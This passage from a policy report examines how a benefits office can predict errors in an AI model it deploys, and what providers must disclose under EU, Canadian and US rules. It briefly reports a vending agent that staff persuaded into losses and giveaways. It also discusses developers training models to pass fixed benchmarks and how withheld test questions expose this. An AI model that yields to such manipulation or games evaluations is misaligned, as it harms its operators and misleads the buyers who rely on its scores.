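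The office should also look separately at the cases it withheld from the firm. The firm may have tuned the old version to the other cases, which would make the 3% figure too favourable.

Either way, the result reaches the limit of 25, so the office should ask the firm to stay on the old version while someone reads the newly wrong cases. If nine of those 12 cases involve scanned letters, the office can test another 150 applications with scanned letters, which will usually reveal more than a larger general test. With separate random samples, the office would need about 1,500 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%. It would need about 550 if it ran both versions on the same cases and results changed as rarely as in the example, where 12 cases became wrong and two became right.

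The office should not assume that the increase in errors is safe just because it is not statistically significant. If the increase is real, it means 800 more wrong suggestions a year, and 560 more wrong decisions if caseworkers accept 70% of them. But an office that reruns its test ten times a year and reacts to every result below the 5% significance level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. This is a reason to read the changed cases before attributing the result to the model.

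### What the EU and Canadian rules would trigger

Neither set of rules clearly requires a new assessment when the model changes. In the EU, the deployer updates its FRIA when it "considers" something out of date, so an office that never retested would have no new results to prompt an update. If an office did retest and found 25 errors, more than it had forecast, it would find it hard to argue that its description of the risks was still current.

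In Canada, a department reviews its Algorithmic Impact Assessment on its own schedule or when the system's functions or scope change. Switching to a new language model that performs the same tasks arguably changes neither, so the review might wait until the scheduled date. The model could have changed several times by then. The department must also monitor outcomes, which may reveal a problem sooner if it measures errors.

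A deployer can make up for much of this by stating in the assessment which changes will trigger a review. The benefits office could say in its FRIA that it will treat the risk element as out of date after any change of model version until it has rerun the 500 cases. A regulator could then ask for the dates of the last model change and the last test. The office could answer only if it knew when the model changed, and the software firm may be the only company that received notice of the change.

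## What must model providers tell deployers today?

Under the EU AI Act, the company behind a language model has to give almost no information directly to an organisation like the benefits office. It must publish a summary of its training content, but its other documentation goes to regulators or to the software firm, and the office depends on the firm to pass on what matters. This chain consists of three duties, and only the first applies in December 2026.

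| Duty | Who owes it | Who benefits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation about the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider | Firms that build the model into their products | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Written agreement, Article 25(4) | Model provider and software firm | The software firm | December 2027 |
| Instructions for use, Article 13 | Software firm | The benefits office | December 2027 |

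The dates in the last two rows come from the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council and apply to listed uses such as deciding on benefits. Until those dates, an EU office has to get the information it needs through its own contract, even if the firm already has the model provider's documentation.

### What the software firm can ask for

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model have a right to documentation. A software firm can therefore ask for it before choosing a model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, these firms need to understand the model well, both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties.

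The provision does not mention deployers. A bank that builds its own assistant on a language model can claim the documentation because it counts as a system provider, but it also takes on a provider's duties. A bank that buys a finished assistant cannot claim the documentation, even if it uses the same model for the same job.

The documentation must enable "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help the firm comply with the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII (ai-act-law.eu, *Annex XII*), most of which have little to do with the model's behaviour.

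| What Annex XII covers | What it tells the firm about behaviour |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | What the provider expects the model to do, but not how well it does it |
| Acceptable use policy | Whether the provider allows benefits decisions at all |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | Whether the model can query an income database, but not whether it reads the answer correctly |
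| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the whole policy manual fits into one request |
| Release date, distribution, software versions, licence and technical requirements | Nothing |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them | Hints at weak spots, such as a language with little training text |

No item requires an error rate, a result for each language or a list of known failures. Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires model providers to record their evaluation results in technical documentation. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the firm building the benefits assistant has no express right to see the results.

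The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for model providers includes a Model Documentation Form. The *Transparency Chapter* (2025) explains that the form collects the required information in one place and marks which items are for downstream providers (firms like the software firm). Those items largely follow Annex XII, so the fields most closely related to the model's behaviour are again intended uses, acceptable use, suitable systems, and inputs and outputs. The provider's methods for detecting bias in its data are part of the fuller record for authorities.

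Companies that sign the Code also commit to answering a downstream firm's requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the firm needs it to understand the model or to comply with the Act. This may be the most useful commitment in the Code for the benefits office, because the firm could ask how well the model reads payslips in Turkish. But the firm has to be willing to ask, and the provider can still refuse by citing trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

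### A hiring tool with 488 questions to answer

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined how much a system provider can do with this documentation. They worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on an example recruitment system, in which another company's language model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist. They turned the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions that a provider should be able to answer.

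A firm can answer some of the questions by testing. For example, developers can delete details from a CV one at a time to see which ones affect the score. The benefits assistant's developers could do the same with medical notes.

Other questions concern the inside of the model, such as whether the firm can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that third-party components carry out. For an open model, the firm might document the scoring algorithm itself. For a closed one, Punzi and colleagues suggest relying on evidence such as the model card, a short description that the supplier writes about its product, which means the firm is passing its supplier's statements on to the regulator.

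Punzi and colleagues conclude that neither the Act nor the Code closes the gap. They describe the information for downstream firms as a strict subset of what authorities can obtain, yet the downstream firm must prove that its system complies. The gap then affects the deployer, which has to explain to a rejected applicant what role the AI played in the decision. In the benefits office, the caseworker giving that explanation would be two steps removed from anyone who might know the answer.

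The paper is convincing about who holds which documents, but the missing documents may not help as much as Punzi and colleagues expect. The fuller documentation includes the reasons for the provider's design choices, which would help a firm complete its technical file but would not show how often the model misreads a payslip. Punzi and colleagues also have not tried the checklist with users in a real project, so nobody knows how many of the 488 questions a firm would have to leave blank.

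### What the contract has to supply

From December 2027, Article 25(4) will require the software firm and the model provider to specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies Article 25(4) covers, so it clearly applies to language models.

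This duty could achieve more than Annex XII because it has no fixed list. The firm will have to declare its assistant's accuracy, so it can argue that it needs the model provider's results on similar documents. The provider can reply that the firm can measure its own product's accuracy. The paragraph does not settle who is right, and a small firm that accepts a large company's standard online terms has little chance to argue the point.

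The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements. The Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. In the meantime, public buyers can borrow from the model contract clauses that a European network on public procurement of AI drafted with the Commission's support.

Article 53 exempts freely licensed models from the documentation duty if the developer has published the weights and certain other details. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Article 25(4) exempts other open-source components from its requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A firm that downloads a model exempt under Article 53 therefore has no claim to the Annex XII documentation, but apparently still needs a written agreement with a developer it may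 never have contacted. Because the firm has the weights, it can test the model as much as it likes.

### What the office can expect from the software firm

The instructions for use are the last link. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, and much of this matches the blanks in the office's impact assessment.

| Required content | Use to the office | What could still be missing |
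|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, how the firm measured it and what could change it | A first estimate of the error rate | Results on the office's own mix of applications |
| Foreseeable circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights | Harms to test for | How often they occur |
| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Error rates for second-language applicants | Everything, if the firm decides that it isn't appropriate |
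| Changes that the firm had planned when it first assessed the system's compliance | Warning of some updates | Changes that the model provider makes later |
| How to collect and interpret logs, "where relevant" | Help with tracing a mistake | Records that only the model provider keeps |

The firm's accuracy figure, which the office will be most tempted to copy into its assessment, may not hold for the office's own caseload. Suppose second-language applicants made up 2% of the firm's test cases but 10% of the office's caseload, and the error rate was 14% for them and 4% for everyone else. The firm would correctly declare an accuracy of 95.8%. The office would get 95%, or 320 more wrong suggestions a year than it would expect from the instructions.

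The office can argue that it is entitled to better instructions. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their own obligations under the same part of the Act, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. If the instructions contain too little information to support a statement about the likelihood of harm, the office could say that they do not meet this standard. No authority or court has had reason to rule on that reading yet, since the duty does not start until December 2027.

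An office that subscribes to a general chat assistant might have a more direct claim to information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions and the contract. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials suggested that such uses were feasible. A model company that sold its own assistant without a consistent exclusion would therefore owe the office instructions for use, because it would also be the system provider. If the company did exclude benefits decisions, an office that used the assistant for them anyway would itself become the provider.

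### Agents and "a good understanding"

The legal standard for the first link in the chain, "a good understanding", is vague for any product. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for agents, whose abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict. A model provider could report that its model does well on many tasks and add a few general warnings about its limits. The firm might find this useless, but it has few ways under the Act to insist on more detail. The Code commits providers to answering further questions only if they have signed it, and they can still dispute what the firm needs to know.

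Accuracy is also harder to declare for an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is unambiguously correct, so a declared accuracy of 96% would mean little unless the firm explained who had decided what counted as correct.

Even a provider that disclosed everything it knew could not warn a deployer about failures it had never seen. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices, and the business lost money. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better there. When the same system moved to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An honest report of the second trial at Anthropic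 would have been favourable, and the newspaper would have learned little from it about what its own staff could persuade the agent to do.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot finish managing risk before release, because some risks appear only with a particular set of tools and users. They are also concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. For the benefits office, better documentation would therefore mean fewer surprises but would not replace a trial with its own caseworkers.

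### The first requests from the AI Office

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce model providers' duties. It sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

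Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied in some other way. Before August, the supervisors had been very cooperative.

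Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that these were requests, not public findings. A software firm cannot learn from them whether the documentation it received is adequate. The AI Office can also request access to a model, require a company to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of its global annual turnover. But according to the European Commission, the office prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first, so problems may well be resolved without outsiders hearing about them.

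Complaints follow the same chain as the documents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which downstream firms can report model providers. Anyone can use a separate complaint tool, but it covers providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, chiefly systems from the same company as the model. The benefits office's assistant and the underlying model come from different companies, so a national authority supervises the assistant. If the benefits office suspects that the model provider is withholding information, the obvious route is to persuade the software firm to report its own supplier, which the firm may be reluctant to do.

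### US rules that start from the customer's assessment

Three sets of US rules instead tie a supplier's disclosure to what the customer needs for its own decisions or assessment.

California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A business that supplies such technology to another business must provide the facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. This is close to what the benefits office would want from the software firm, but it would not help a city, because the state's privacy law applies to businesses and not to public bodies. The rule also covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, so it probably would not cover an assistant whose suggestions a person properly reviews. A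 supplier that has never measured its errors by language would also have no facts about them to provide.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers, as far as feasible, the documentation they needed to complete an impact assessment, such as model cards. Lawmakers then postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and debated replacing the law with a narrower one. The 2024 text therefore shows how a legislature can write such a duty, but it is a less reliable guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

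The most detailed of the three is a federal rule for health software, which the US health department finalised in January 2024. Developers of certified health-record software that supply a predictive tool with it must let users see 31 "source attributes", including the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the process for checking fairness, performance measures and the update schedule. For some attributes, such as external validation, the software must show when the information is not available. This is more transparent than Canada's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring answer, because a doctor can see which information is missing.

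In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements, so hospitals cannot rely on them. The full disclosure duty also covered only tools that the software developer supplied, so a hospital that added another company's tool could find the source-attribute fields empty.

All three sets of rules put the main duty on the company that supplies the finished tool. If that company built its product on another company's language model, it can pass on only what it knows, so the customer may get full information about the product but little about the model. Article 53 of the EU AI Act is unusual in placing duties on the model provider.

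### What providers publish in practice

The benefits office can also look at what model providers tell the public. When Dalerci and colleagues compared 39 models for German public bodies, they scored each model's public documentation on 21 questions they had derived from the Code's Transparency Chapter and its form. A clear answer earned two points, a partial answer one, and a missing answer none. The totals ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42.

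Providers generally documented the basics well, such as a model's name, architecture and means of access. They documented computing and energy worst, with an average score of 11.5%, and gave no figure for the energy used in training for 33 of the 39 models. A benefits office can do without that figure, but it has more reason to worry about two other poorly documented areas, the safeguards for training data and the measures against bias.

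Companies that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher overall. They did better mainly on intended uses and guidance for deployment, which are among the more useful topics for someone choosing a model. Dalerci and colleagues collected the documents between March and May 2026, before the AI Office had enforcement powers, so a later study might find higher scores.

The scores involve some judgement. When the researchers had a program score the same documents, its scores initially differed from the human ones on 27% of the items. After they corrected mistakes and wrote clearer rules, the scores still differed on 16%, or roughly 130 of 819. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. The study also leaves out documents that providers share privately with software firms, so it is a poor measure of compliance with Article 53, though it gives a fair picture of what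 a deployer without a contract can find.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is a wider measure. Companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 in its December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had made the criteria stricter, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a company can evidently publish much more than most do and stay in business.

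Neither set of scores measures how well a model works. A provider could earn full marks for describing its model's intended uses and training data even if the model missed one disability exemption in ten. But Dalerci and colleagues have published their full scoring table, with a reason and sources for each score. If the office's model is among the 39, an official can see in a few minutes which questions have no public answer and send them to the software firm before signing the contract.

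## What would providers need to hand over for deployers to predict behaviour?

The benefits office could predict how its assistant will behave much better if its suppliers gave it eight things: a fixed version with notice of changes, test results it can examine item by item, results broken down by language and group, known failures, an account of the filters, reports of incidents, a place to test, and permission to publish what it finds. Nearly all of these concern what the model does rather than how the provider built it. No current rule requires all eight. The model provider can supply only part of each, because the software firm builds on the model with its own instructions, search and connections.

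Some providers already publish parts of this list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the widest record of what they disclose, covering the leading models of 13 companies as of May 2025. Some of these companies may disclose more now.

### Versions and test results

The office needs a fixed version identifier to know which model its error rate describes, so every other forecast depends on this item. All 13 companies in the index published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. OpenAI gives many of its models dated names and lets a program look up their shutdown dates. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their use, broken down by model. If the software firm forwarded such a record each month, the office could check that the model it tested was handling its applications.

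But a model's name may not be enough. Providers can serve the same model at different levels of quantisation, a way of compressing the weights that saves computing power and can change some answers. A useful identifier would also cover the compression and the filters. The firm has to add version numbers for its own instructions and search, and a list of the databases the assistant can reach. The notice should also give the retirement date for the service the firm uses, since Anthropic warns that dates can differ between cloud platforms.

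Item-by-item test results would help the office estimate its error rate before running its own tests. Suppose the model provider reports 94% accuracy on 2,000 questions about documents. The individual results show 99% accuracy on the 1,600 questions about typed documents and 74% on the 400 about scanned ones. If 60% of the office's documents are scans, it should expect about 84% accuracy (0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 74%). The overall figure alone would have led it to expect an error rate of 6% instead of 16%. This estimate assumes that the provider's scans are about as hard to read as the office's, which an official could check by looking at some of them.

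Deployers also need the instructions and settings used in each test, because nobody can repeat the test without them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts behind them. Only IBM did so for risk tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a buyer could not tell how much of a score came from memorised answers. The software firm would also have to provide test results for the complete assistant, since a model that reads scans perfectly can still receive the wrong page of the policy manual.

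### Languages, known failures and filters

To predict which applicants the errors will affect, the office needs the error rate for each language and the number of letters tested. If the provider tested only 40 Turkish letters and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. The provider has no benefit applicants to study, but it can report how well the model reads letters in each language and whether its answers change when only the name on a document changes.

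The index has a question about the mixture of languages in the training data, which IBM disclosed, but none about performance by language. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five facts about their data that the index covers. The firm would have to add the assistant's error rates by language. It should also explain how it handles translation and how it checked the quality, a question that Punzi and colleagues include in their checklist for recruitment systems.

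A list of known failures would help the office choose test cases. A useful entry would give the condition, the failure rate, a way to reproduce the failure and a workaround, such as "misses footnotes in tables that run over a page, in 18 of 150 tests; split the table first". The office could then select past applications with long tables and count how often the assistant missed something. A general warning that "the model may make mistakes" would not help with this. Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published results of risk tests when they released the model. The software firm should add failures that its own product introduces, such as a search that returns last year's income limits.

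Filters and refusals can stop important facts from reaching the caseworker. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that its developer has adjusted to avoid racist language. It may then be useless for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. In the benefits office, 3,000 applications a year might include notes about violence or self-harm. If a filter removed details from 2% of them, 60 people would have incomplete summaries, and some could lose an exemption.

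A useful description would include the categories the filter blocks and how often it wrongly blocks ordinary office documents. The assistant should also mark every place where the filter has removed something, so that a caseworker can open the original note. Eight companies published lists of the safeguards they added after the main training. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published tests of how well these safeguards worked, but no company published enough for outsiders to repeat such tests.

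### Incidents, a test copy and permission to publish

An incident feed would alert the office to failures that other customers had already encountered. Each entry should give the date, the versions affected, what went wrong, and whether customers need to retest. OpenAI included most of these details when it reported the bug in reading images in its changelog in September 2026, but many of the changelog's entries only announce new products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies on monitoring after release, including whether they disclose major security and misuse incidents. Companies earned 43% of the points on average, with IBM earning all of them and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earning none.

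The office could not calculate an error rate from a feed, because twelve reports of missed exemptions could come from a thousand applications or a million. Raman and colleagues also point out that people may not realise a system has harmed them. The office should use the reports to choose what to test. The software firm could make the feed much more relevant by adding anonymous reports from its other customers, since another city's benefits office will have seen more misread payslips than the model provider has.

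To forecast the effect of an update, the office needs a test copy of the assistant, which the firm has to build. The copy must combine the new model version with the live system's filters and search, and stay unchanged until the test ends. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching. In some cases it may also let them pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which could keep the old version running while the office retests.

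The office should keep its test cases and results in its own files. OpenAI made its hosted evaluation tool read-only and set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026, so customers who had built tests there had to move them.

The test copy and the live assistant should both produce logs that the office is entitled to obtain. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. When the state auditor requested data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which impeded later audits.

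The contract should also let the office run automated tests, try to break the test copy, share results with other public bodies and publish them after giving the firm time to respond. The model provider's terms need to allow the same, because every test query goes to its model. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that protect good-faith research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow good practice. IBM received full marks for monitoring, so it at least discloses its policy on legal action against such researchers. Without permission to share results, an office could find a serious fault and be unable to warn other cities.

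### One page for the benefits office

The completed handover might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | From the model provider | Added by the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Version and notice | Version of 1 October, uncompressed; six months' notice of retirement | Assistant 4.2; can read the policy manual and the income database but change neither; 60 days' notice of any update |
| Test results | 94% on 2,000 document questions, with every question, instruction and setting | 26 wrong suggestions on 400 invented applications, with every file |
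| Languages and groups | 9 errors on 150 Turkish letters; Tigrinya untested | 12 errors on 100 second-language applications, 14 on 300 others |
| Known failures | Misses footnotes in tables that run over a page | Search can return last year's income limits if the question names no year |
| Filters | Removes details of self-harm and marks the gap | Shows the mark to the caseworker; 3 of 200 test notes lost details |
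| Incidents | Feed of faults, with the versions affected | Two reports from other cities since June |
| Test copy and logs | Old and new versions available together for 60 days | Test copy for the last 30 of those days; logs kept for a year |
| Terms | Customers' own customers may run tests | Office may publish results after 30 days |

The error rate in the firm's tests was 6.5% (26 out of 400), but a quarter of the test applications were in a second language, compared with a tenth of the office's. Weighted for the office's caseload, the rate is 5.4%, or about 2,160 wrong suggestions a year. The sample is small, so the true rate on applications like these could be from about 3% to 8%. Even so, this estimate is a far better starting point than "medium", and the office can check it against real applications.

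The handover would change the six blanks in the risk element of the office's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as follows.

| Blank | After the handover | What the office still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant misstates a rule or misses an exemption | Narrower: a first estimate of 5.4% for all wrong suggestions | Test real applications and count serious errors separately |
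| The error rate for each language | Partly filled: 12% for second-language applications as a group | Test the main languages separately, and Tigrinya at all |
| How many wrong suggestions caseworkers accept | Open | Test its own staff |
| Which records the assistant can reach | Closed | Have its IT staff confirm the permissions |
| When the model will change, and what will be different | Date closed, effect open | Rerun its 500 cases on the new version |
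| Whether the written reasons match what produced the suggestion | Open | Let applicants contest the facts and the rule directly |

Even when a provider hands over a lot of information, the deployer can fill in only one blank completely. The deployer still won't know what share of errors its staff will accept, because no provider can measure that in advance. Brännström and colleagues likewise found in their recruitment case that responsibility for automation bias could in practice shift to the organisation using the tool. The blank about reasons also can't be fully filled in, because nothing on the list would reliably show whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

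### Would this expose secrets or help attackers?

Any paying customer, including a competitor, could already measure most of the behaviour on the list, which weakens providers' otherwise fair objection that competitors would read whatever they published. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. The index attributes this to business customers taking on some of a model's risk and therefore demanding more information. If that is right, disclosure can help providers sell to businesses.

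The highest scorer among them, IBM, releases its model's weights openly, so it has less to hide than a company whose whole business is a closed model. The objection is strongest for the provider's own system instructions, exact filter settings, and test documents that belong to somebody else. The office does not need to see these itself. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors and with testers hired to break into their systems.

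Attackers are a more serious worry. If the office published that its assistant overlooks income figures in pale grey type, some applicants would start submitting payslips with the figures in pale grey. A list of the exact phrases that trigger a filter would likewise show people how to avoid it. Publishing a weakness before it is fixed can make matters worse, even though secrecy doesn't fix it.

The level of detail therefore matters. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* judges that disclosure at this level of detail weakens security little or not at all. A provider could likewise publish a filter's categories and error rates but not its trigger phrases. It should report an unfixed weakness privately to the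 software firm and the office, so that they can add a manual check, and publish the weakness once it is fixed.

### Would providers simply learn to pass the tests?

Once buyers compare models on a fixed set of questions, developers have a reason to train for those questions, and to some extent they would. Item-by-item publication makes this easier. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming, and a tester can do this by releasing some questions and withholding others of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 97% of 500 released questions right but only 91% of 500 withheld ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so the buyer should ignore the score on the released questions.

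The office protects its own test set in the same way, by withholding cases from the software firm. A firm that learns to do well on a constantly changing sample of real applications has made a good product. The objection largely holds for the model provider's published scores, though, and a buyer should trust them less the longer the questions have been public.

### Small suppliers and unforeseen uses

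The software firm may have ten employees. Suppose the first handover takes 200 hours and each of four updates a year takes 40, for a total of 360 hours in the first year. That is six hours per customer if the firm has 60 customers, but 120 if it has three, in which case it may decide to leave the public sector. Large suppliers would find the paperwork easier and could face less competition as a result.

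Raman and colleagues want rules that avoid overburdening companies with fewer resources, and suggest that a provider that cannot afford to do the research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. The software firm could do this by giving the office a test copy, logs and permission to publish, and leaving most of the testing to its customers. Lack of money is a weak excuse for the larger model providers. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66 in the index, while Google scored 41. The excuse is more reasonable for a firm with few customers, and a city that wants results in ten languages from such a firm should expect to pay for them.

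Model providers also argue, correctly, that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but the eight items require them to report only what they have tested and seen. A provider can disclose that its model misses footnotes without anticipating its use for housing benefit. Providers also already know about some uses. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with its model.

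The argument is much stronger against using disclosure as a replacement for local testing. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than how a firm configured the agent. Vendors specify tasks precisely in their evaluations, whereas a busy manager may describe the job in one sentence. If the office let its assistant act on a vague instruction such as "deal with incomplete applications", even a perfect report on the model would not show whether the assistant would write to the applicants or close their files.

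### Independent assessors

Providers could give a few trusted assessors deeper access instead of handing information to thousands of deployers. Kalkar and colleagues propose this for ordinary uses of AI as well as for the most dangerous models. They divide the evidence assessors need into upstream and downstream information. Developers hold the upstream information, such as training data, version records and pre-release error rates. Downstream information includes logs, complaints and how staff work with the tool. The organisations that use AI hold much of it, but often nobody collects it.

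Under the proposal, an assessor would write down in advance what it wants to find out and which evidence it needs. If a company refused to provide evidence, an arbitration body could make a binding decision. The assessor could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not get a good result by withholding information. Canada's instruction to pick the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown has the opposite effect.

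The results would come in several versions. The benefits office would learn how the model performs in its own service without seeing the provider's trade secrets, and the provider would not see the office's confidential records. This could work well for filter settings and unpublished bad results, which the office has no other way to learn about.

Carrying out an assessment for every office would be expensive. Under the proposal, a finding applies only to the version, users and setting that the assessor examined, so one city could not automatically rely on another's. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a three-month assessment would be out of date by the time it was finished unless the software firm had kept the old version.

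Payment is another difficulty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to a different agency if they didn't like the rating. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want companies to pay into a common fund whose administrator would choose the assessor. They expect organisations that adopt AI to contribute eventually too, so a city might have to pay as well. (Their own affiliations include organisations that work on AI evaluation, which gives them an interest in the idea.)

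Most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate assessors but does not require anyone to hire them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five assessors. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. An audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would be valuable but would not help the benefits office predict misread payslips.

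### Shared tests and joint purchasing

Organisations in a sector can share the work of testing without waiting for new institutions. Dalerci and colleagues have already built tests for German public bodies, and Kalkar and colleagues want research and measurement institutes to provide shared test materials. If 20 towns built the 500-case set together, each town's experts would spend eight or nine hours on it, plus time on local cases. The towns would need to keep some of the shared cases secret from suppliers.

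Joint purchasing is the best way to obtain the other items on the list, since a group of cities would have some of the bargaining power that the Dutch government had with Microsoft. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in public procurement, with especially strict ones for high-stakes uses. A group of cities could start by asking for permission to test the model and publish the results, which is easy for the supplier to grant and makes everything else easier to check.

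But if every city buys the same assistant, an applicant it misjudges in one city will probably be misjudged in the same way in the next. Raman and colleagues warn about this effect in jobs, education and housing. A failure at the shared supplier can also affect every city at once. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that banks choose a fallback for each model in advance, picking the model from another provider that is next best at the specific skill the work requires. The difference in scores is a rough estimate of how much performance they would lose by switching. The fallback would still need its own security and legal review. Cities that buy together could do the same and pay for the review only once.

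### Liability and bans

Lawmakers could also make providers liable for the harm their systems cause, which would give them a financial reason to find errors themselves. The European Commission proposed a mild version of this in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

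Liability would do little to help the office make a forecast, because courts act after the harm. Someone who loses a month's rent money is also unlikely to sue, and might not be able to prove whether the model, the search or the caseworker caused the mistake. Raman and colleagues warn that providers and deployers can each blame the other when nobody outside knows who supplied what.

The office could get some of the benefit through a contract that requires the software firm to declare an error rate, and to pay for rechecking past decisions if the office's tests find a clearly higher one. The firm would then have a reason not to declare an unrealistically low rate, while competition would discourage it from declaring a very high one. Few small firms could persuade a large model provider to share the cost of rechecking, so the penalty would need to be small enough not to bankrupt the firm.

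The strictest option is to bar uses that nobody can assess. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a similar measure, a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. Under a bar, providers would have to make their products testable in order to sell them. But a bar would also preserve the office's current practices, including any unfair manual decisions that nobody has measured.

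The bar would probably not apply to the benefits assistant as a whole, because the office can measure its main errors with black-box access. It would be more relevant to an agent that can change files through thousands of different sequences of steps. The office could still apply the principle to part of its caseload. Neither supplier has tested the assistant in Tigrinya, so caseworkers could handle Tigrinya applications without its suggestions until the office has tested it on enough of them.
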